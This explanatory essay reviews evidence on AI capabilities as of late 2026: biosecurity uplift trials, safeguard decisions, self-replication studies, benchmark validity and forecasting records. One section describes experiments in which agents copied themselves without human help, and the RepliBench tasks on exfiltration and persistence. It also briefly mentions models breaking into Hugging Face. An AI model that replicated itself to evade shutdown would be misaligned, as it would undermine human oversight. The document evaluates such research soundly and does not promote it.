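Many people attributed the laboratory result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks for a task that began with choosing materials on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so the rest seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

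But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% may be too high for the group as a whole, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab.

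Exams also tend to use cleaner evidence than a laboratory produces. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that images chosen for published papers may lack the ambiguity of daily lab work, which includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. Exams also give credit for each correct answer, whereas one bad step can make a whole experiment fail.

Even a clear result in a trial would not translate directly into danger. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they expected a fivefold uplift in a future trial to go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Someone who can do the laboratory work still needs the motive, the materials and the ability to avoid detection. The trials also concentrate on novices. According to *Artificial intelligence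 and biosecurity* (2026), experts are more likely to gain speed and breadth than basic competence, and they start closer to the skill needed to cause harm.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Developers often activate safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. Activation therefore shows only that the company considers the danger too likely to ignore, not that the model has the ability. Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model had the ability. They would be worth the money if the chance that it does were more than one in a thousand.

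In the best-known case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic training make weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Its own trials contributed to the decision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day without the stricter protections. In July 2025 OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, but acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence.

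Anthropic made a firmer claim on 1 September 2026, when it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote only that it would "treat" that model as having the ability to help with a known weapon. The judgement about Mythos 5.1 is a claim that the ability exists, but it rests mostly on Anthropic's own tests. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models more than a year older, so it can neither confirm nor refute that judgement.

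A decision that a model is below a threshold can be just as hard to check. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 cannot yet replace those rare experts, but objects that the company hasn't said what score would have changed its conclusion.

In computer security, OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level, and it initially limited the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Real-world evidence already supported that assessment, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

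Changes in safeguards are also a poor measure of ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with deliberately cautious filters that sometimes caught harmless requests (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By August it had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The purpose was to reduce false alarms, and Fable 5 had not become any less capable of helping with dangerous work.

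### Had models crossed the self-replication red line?

A red line is an ability that people say AI must never be allowed to have. Self-replication is a common example, because an AI system that could copy itself from computer to computer might be impossible to shut down. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents built on two freely available models had already crossed this line. The agents made working copies of themselves without human help in 50% of trials with Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90% of those with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

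The main objection is that the set-up removed most of the difficulty. The researchers told each agent to replicate and gave it control of a computer that already held its model's files. The agent had to start a second copy there, which is close to installing a program. To spread against people's wishes, a leading model would have to get its files past its developer's security, find computers powerful enough to run them, and keep the copies going while people tried to shut them down.

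*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defends this approach by arguing that earlier evaluators tested only separate parts of the task. That is a fair point, because an agent that can do every part may still fail to combine them. But completing the whole task in an easy setting doesn't show that an agent can do the hard parts.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, tested those parts separately, with 20 families of tasks covering resources, model files, copying and survival. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts would meet it. On the hardest versions of the tasks, Claude met it for only 9 families. It struggled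 to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that current models were not a credible self-replication threat but were improving quickly.

Whether models had crossed the line in 2024 therefore depends on where people draw it. They could copy themselves when given everything they needed, but nobody had shown that they could spread against resistance. The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 is stronger evidence about one part of that task, getting into other people's computers, but it doesn't show that the models could also have moved their own files there and kept them running.

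## Does success in mathematics and code carry over to other work?

By December 2026, models' greatest successes were in mathematics, programming and computer security. If these successes all come from one broad ability, a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis should soon be as good at running a company or planning a military campaign. If models instead have many separate abilities, they could be superhuman in a few fields for years and mediocre in the rest.

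The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the successes reveal much about general intelligence. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that METR's time horizons cover only software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and sensibly discussing its plot. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies to arguments of this kind that people confuse models being worse at something with models not improving quickly at it. Todd thinks models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and are improving at that too.

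### Why training favours work that software can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Software can grade thousands of programs or proofs accurately in an hour. It cannot grade research directions this way, because a direction may take two years to succeed or fail.

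Expert opinion can replace the software, but experts are slow and often disagree. If an editor picks the better of two essays 60% of the time, a majority vote of 65 such editors, judging independently, would be right about 95% of the time. Training a model to write essays would then be expensive but possible, which supports Todd's view that verifiability is a matter of degree. But more votes don't correct a mistake the editors share. If most of them prefer confident prose, the model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

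Recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in recent training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed a change there.

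### Looking for a common ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a method that psychologists use to study human abilities, looks for a small number of hidden abilities that could produce such a pattern. Its basic equation is

***x*** = ***Lf*** + ***e***

Here ***x*** is the list of a model's test scores, ***f*** is the list of its hidden abilities, and ***e*** is the error in each score. The table ***L*** contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. Researchers choose the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. If there is only one hidden ability and the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

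Researchers can also use the method to check construct validity. Two mathematics tests should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates just as strongly with the quiz, researchers have no evidence that it measures mathematics in particular rather than a general skill at benchmarks.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes three earlier studies that found a lot of overlap between tests.

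| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 34 tasks | Three factors, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | One general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variation in scores |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 7 benchmarks | The largest component accounts for about 80% of the variation |

Ilić and Gignac tried to group the tests by the abilities psychologists find in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that model didn't fit the data. They called their general factor "Artificial General Ability", by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence.

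A common factor need not be an ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age. Model size could play the same role as a child's age. A larger model usually knows more law and chemistry and writes better code, even if those skills have nothing else in common. One of Burnell and colleagues' factors had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor, but better training data, more skilled developers or leaked test questions could also raise many scores together.

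Kearns built a statistical model that separates a language model's size from its abilities. In it, size affects several distinct abilities, which determine test scores with some measurement error. Kearns applied the method to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available language models. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after adjustment for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than a rival method that ignores measurement error.

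The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of a single general ability than they seem. That is only partly reassuring, because distinct abilities will still rise together if developers keep building larger models. But training a model on mathematics problems doesn't make it larger, so it may not raise other abilities in the same way. Kearns's data cannot settle this, since they include none of the leading models of 2026. A developer could get better evidence by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics, leaving another copy alone, and comparing the two on unrelated work.

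### Easy questions and poor eyesight

If models had the same mix of abilities as people, they would rarely fail at what people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are simple for most people but that at least one model had got wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Eighteen models each answered every question six times, without tools.

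The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% by this stricter standard, which the last three columns of the table use.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | Mathematics and algorithms only | Vision only |
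|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

Astra nearly always failed the same few questions and nearly always passed the rest, so its score fell only from 97.8% to 92.4% when it had to get all 16 answers to a question right. If its mistakes had fallen at random, the score would have dropped to 70% (0.978^16). Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions on which its answers varied. Inconsistent answers are worse for users, because a trial run may not reveal the problem.

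People might not meet the stricter standard either. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three out of four people solved. Someone who made random mistakes at that rate would get four such questions in a row right 68% of the time. No one answered the same question twice, so the exam doesn't show whether people are more consistent than models.

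Models and people tended to struggle with different kinds of questions. People did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and best on visual ones (84%), while models averaged 98% on the first kind and 83% on the second. The human figures include questions that Kelly and colleagues later removed, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to do better where people did worse. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right.

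About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Thinking for longer did little to help, because reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model never picked up from the image. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort went from low to high, its score under the strict standard rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

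Poor vision also limits what agents can do. In January, METR (2026) reported that models' time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, which suggests it would struggle with the coffee test.

However, this weakness is shrinking quickly. Fable 5.2 scored twice as high on vision as Fable 5.1. So far, vision seems to be lagging rather than stalled.

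### Work without an answer key

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tests of judgement. The first asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The two findings are compatible if a design can be competent without being worth running.

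In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the LMCA dataset, which was among the tasks in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 and is described there as a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents LMCA, which contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a person has rated each critique on seven qualities, such as strength, clarity and whether it addresses a central point. The model rates the same critiques, and its penalty depends on how far its ratings are from the person's, with half of the weight on overall quality.

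Such a test measures agreement with a human rater. A model that noticed a subtle flaw the rater had missed would lose marks for it, so the test could not detect superhuman judgement. Judgement is also hard to train, because the nearest thing to an answer key is another person's opinion.

METR saw a similar contrast within a single model in June. Claude Mythos 5 solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026). METR (2026) called the later Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but deliberately limited that claim to performance "on verifiable tasks".

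There is little evidence about judgement. Faisal notes that the November update had few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is fast progress, but the scale is coarse and nobody knows how far apart its steps are.

### Success in other subjects

Models have also done well outside mathematics and programming. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 did better than most expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

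Todd finds it hard to name any kind of task on which models aren't improving rapidly. One of Todd's examples is LMCA, which contains arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models can be worse than people at such work and still be catching up.

The virology result is evidence that models are good at more than mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence that they are good at work that is hard to verify, because someone had already written each question and settled its answer.

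GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, met fewer than half of Reilly and colleagues' criteria when it had to choose the next step in real laboratory projects. Models seem to be much better at answering a question than at deciding which question to ask. How well they do seems to depend more on whether someone has already made the question precise than on its subject.

### From test scores to useful work

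Even in programming, a model can pass a test without doing useful work. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. The tests check whether a patch works, but maintainers also care whether other people can read it and whether it fits the rest of the project, because they will have to maintain the code for years. SWE-bench scores can therefore be too high. They can also be too low, because some of the tests reject correct solutions.

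METR's trials of working programmers measure usefulness more directly. In early 2025, AI slowed experienced developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed them up materially, but that the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it.

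Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks where AI helps from the study, the measured saving falls to 14%. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done in a day.

Results on paid work are harder to interpret. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, so models should fail more often on expensive jobs. OpenAI found no such relationship, and the METR researcher who discusses the result doesn't know why. In Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work, models fell short of an employee's standard. In Naam's analysis of Google's internal data, the longest tasks that models completed 80% of the time were only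 about nine minutes long.

When models first reached hour-long tasks, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why they hadn't already automated a lot of work, as they should have if they could do most jobs of that length.

Slow adoption may be part of the answer. If AI could double the speed of a tenth of the economy's work, but only a fifth of the people who do that work used it, output would rise by about 1%, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. One would expect small gains from uneven models, slow adoption, or both.

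### Does unevenness make a model less dangerous?

A model's abilities can be uneven. In 2025, Hendrycks and co-authors scored models on ten abilities and gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57% overall. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

A missing ability protects people only if the harmful task needs it and nothing else can supply it. Suppose a fraud requires persuasive messages, working malicious code and the correct reading of a blurred identity card, and a model has a 95% chance of managing each of the first two and a 30% chance of managing the third. It would succeed 27% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an accomplice who reads the card. Software can also fill gaps. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, an adapter preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves.

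Uneven abilities are therefore more reassuring about AI systems acting alone than about misuse. A system that had to run mines and power stations without people would need good vision and skilful robots. One trying to take control of a government would need to make sound plans over months, with few chances to learn from failure. A criminal could misuse a model that is good at hacking even if it lacked these other abilities.

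Uneven ability can make a model more dangerous. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. An agent that is excellent at breaking into computer systems but poor at judging what its instructions permit can do damage that an agent mediocre at both could not. People may also trust a model's plans too much if its proofs are always right.

Any protection that AI's weak judgement offers may be temporary. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but he expects existing trends to make AI superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks within about four years. He argues that this could take as little as one year, because a better learning algorithm would close the gaps, and searching for one is work that a computer can check.

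This is the strongest reason to worry about success in checkable fields, even if that success doesn't carry over directly to other work. But being able to check an answer is not enough to find one. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the models could measure how well each attempt worked, but their methods still fell far short of the one humans had invented.

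## How well were the milestones forecast, and how much should one revise?

By December 2026, enough dated forecasts about AI could be checked to show some patterns. Forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics, but were more accurate when predicting most benchmarks a year ahead. Several technology leaders made famous predictions that progress would be faster than it was.

### Forecasts that were too slow

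AI Impacts asks AI researchers when AI will be able to do various tasks, including solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024, the median answer for that task from over 1,000 researchers was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

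Other groups were also surprised. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) on its LEAP panel about the same milestone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. An early success is consistent with that figure, so near-term forecasts are a fairer test. Todd, who was on the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

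Forecasters had little data because people had solved only one of the seven problems, as Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* points out. One solution in 25 years is about 4% a year, or 8% over two years, which is close to Todd's figure. But that rate comes from human mathematicians, so it is weak evidence of how quickly AI might solve the rest.

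The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came sooner than people expected. Terence Tao had guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. In the panel's thirteenth round, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026, and the Riemann proof appeared on 20 November.

The table compares some more routine forecasts with what happened. The 2025 forecasts come from a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and Todd reports the rest.

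| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% by the end of 2025 (survey median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
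| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends. He also expected scores to rise by equal amounts, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The formula behind Epoch AI's index supports this, because each rise roughly doubles the odds of success.

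Forecasters can also overcorrect. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. By November the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. If so, the January forecast was too low, but the March one may have been too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

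### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September. One was right, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were all too fast:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton).
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive).
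- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive).

Amodei's prediction came true about a year late inside Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September 2026.

Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, without saying exactly what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets the term as AI that could advance AI research without human help about as fast as people do, and could do virtually all the remote scientific work in most relevant fields. METR found in October that AI could not yet by itself make the most important contributions to model training, so the forecast, interpreted this way, will probably prove too early.

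The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI research taking off during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of its events was taking about 18 months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion.

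The project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the year 2027 was always Daniel Kokotajlo's single most likely date, but his median, the date by which he gave a 50% chance, was already 2028. In December 2025 the team's new forecast put superintelligence in 2034, as Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). In November the team expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

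### Do the errors lean one way?

Researchers and superforecasters in surveys have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, while technology leaders have mostly expected them too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predict will happen in six months takes six to 18. Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate, since most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026 and there has been none.

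This record probably exaggerates both kinds of error. AI Forecast Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, and predictions become prominent partly by being extreme. Todd wrote just after the breakthroughs in mathematics, when forecasts of slow progress looked most wrong.

People also remember unlikely events that happened better than unlikely events that didn't. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to each of 40 dramatic events. If they are perfectly calibrated, about four of the events will happen. Journalists will write about those four and note that experts had given them only a 10% chance, but they won't write about the other 36. The superforecasters' 10% for another Millennium problem therefore doesn't by itself show that they are bad at forecasting. To test that, one would have to check every event to which they gave about 10%.

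In a 2022 forecasting tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

There is still good evidence that informed forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress, especially in mathematics and programming. But several of their worst errors happened because few people foresaw how well training on checkable problems would work. These errors are therefore closer to one large mistake than to many separate ones, which makes them weaker evidence that the same forecasters are underestimating progress in robotics or company management.

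### How wording decides the outcome

Two forecasters can agree about what will happen and still give different answers, because small differences in a question's wording change what counts. The table applies four wordings to the Millennium problems as of early December 2026.

| Question | What has to happen | Position |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | Met by the Riemann proof |
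| Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) | An AI "operating independently" solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Not yet met |
| The official prize, as described in Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) | A refereed journal or similar publishes the solution, at least two years pass, and mathematicians broadly accept it | Late 2028 at the earliest |
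| *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* | One named team publishes a solution | OpenAI's result doesn't count |

The median forecast on the Metaculus question was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof would probably not meet that question's criteria even after publication, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the gap between 2026 and 2035 doesn't show that the forecasters were nine years out.

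Metaculus, a forecasting website, also has two widely quoted questions about when AGI will arrive. One is about "weakly general" AI, which requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American school exam), and explore the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web could easily break that limit, however good it is at mathematics.

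The stricter question requires an AI, among other things, to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert-style probing and to assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands. An AI that automated all office work but couldn't control a robot would not count. A change in the forecast date may therefore reflect news about robots rather than language models.

Whether AI has matched the best human forecasters is in dispute. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted this would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 the Institute judged, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on the Institute's benchmark.

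Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disagrees. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that superforecasters still lead the overall table. On questions taken from prediction markets, they score 0.40 and the nearest AI scores 0.59 (lower is better). The company also objects that the benchmark leaves out teamwork and forecast updating.

In a separate contest, reported in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. A gap that small could easily be chance, but four of the professionals individually beat every bot. Cowen was therefore right if "match" means that a good AI team is statistically level with a good human team, but the contest doesn't yet support him if it means that the best AI is as good as the best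 person.

Even researchers who write a question can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP asked panellists to predict how other people would later judge the pace of AI progress, but the Institute at first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*. Such predictions can differ a lot from probabilities, because someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

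### Revising with Bayes' rule

When a model passes a milestone, the new odds that it has the ability are, by Bayes' rule, the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the result is with the ability than without it.

Suppose a reader gives a model a 10% chance of having some general ability, or odds of 1 to 9. A particular result has a 60% chance of occurring if the model has the ability. If the model lacks it, the chance is 20%, or 50% if an artefact such as leaked answers could also produce the result.

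| What the reader learns | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| The result occurs, with no artefact | 1/9 × (60 ÷ 20) = 3/9 | 25% |
| The result occurs, but an artefact could explain it | 1/9 × (60 ÷ 50) = 1.2/9 | About 12% |
| The result does not occur (no artefact) | 1/9 × (40 ÷ 80) = 0.5/9 | About 5% |

One should revise the forecast much less if the result may be an artefact, even though it looks just as impressive. Checking for leaked answers or hidden human help is therefore more useful than arguing about how hard the task was.

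The last row is easy to forget. Without an artefact, the reader should expect a success 24% of the time (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). The average of the two possible revisions, 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, is 10%, the same as the starting estimate. A reader who would raise the estimate after a success must therefore lower it after a failure, because otherwise it can only rise, whatever the results.

Tadepalli (2026) suspects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people made this mistake in November, and calls their revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". As evidence on the other side, he argues that if AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled away from Google, but Google's newest public models have largely caught up.

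### Milestones that share a cause

Repeating the calculation for each new success is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that, once we know whether the model has the ability, one success does not change the probability of the others. In that case, three results that are each three times as likely with the ability as without it would multiply the odds by 27, raising a probability of 10% to 75%.

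An olympiad medal, a high FrontierMath score and a solved open problem are not independent in this sense. Heavy training on checkable mathematics could produce all three in a model with no general ability. Suppose that after the first success, each further one has a 90% chance if the model has general ability and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Each further success then multiplies the odds of general ability by only 1.125, and the three together raise the reader's probability from 10% to about 30%.

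A success of a different kind would change the estimate more. If the same model also ran a laboratory project well for six months, training on mathematics would be a poor explanation, so the result would still be much more likely if the model had the general ability than if it lacked it.

Forecasts made with different methods can also share a cause. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. It defines this arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI.

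| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The team's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

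Five methods agree to within about 18 months, but this is weaker support than it seems because most of them depend on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data. If those are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

### Why forecasters read the same evidence differently

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A 35% to 65% chance, depending on the team member, of AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. |
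| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. |
| Ege Erdil, researcher | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Median of 2040 for full automation. |

Patel had earlier estimated that superintelligence was most of a decade away, or more. In the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes Patel's change as one of many revisions that followed METR's report. Erdil gave the figures in the table during a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November.

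Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from wording. The AI Futures Project's dates are for AI research and office work, while full automation could also include physical work, which needs robots and factories. The rest of the gap comes from at least three premises.

**How much AI has already sped up research.** Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has sped up research by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. A result this unlikely is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's share would be a speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.4, and the low end would hardly justify revising the forecast.

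Tadepalli thinks the truth is nearer the low end. He had earlier shown that researchers working seven times as fast could explain most of the acceleration. But by Ryan Greenblatt's formula, a company with such researchers would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up only 30% of the team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies work about 1.3 times as fast. That is far below seven, though the comparison understates AI's total help because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI's result may not apply to Anthropic.

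In the AI Futures Project's model, AI that surpasses human AI researchers soon learns to surpass experts in other fields. People who expect longer timelines often reply that other fields need data that nobody can collect quickly, such as the results of slow experiments or years of business decisions. Tadepalli finds this plausible and points out that METR's report doesn't test this view, since METR studied only AI research. The report therefore gives readers who held the view before November little reason to abandon it.

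Patel expects AI development to follow the same path as mathematics. That is more likely for the parts of AI development that a computer can score than for choosing research directions.

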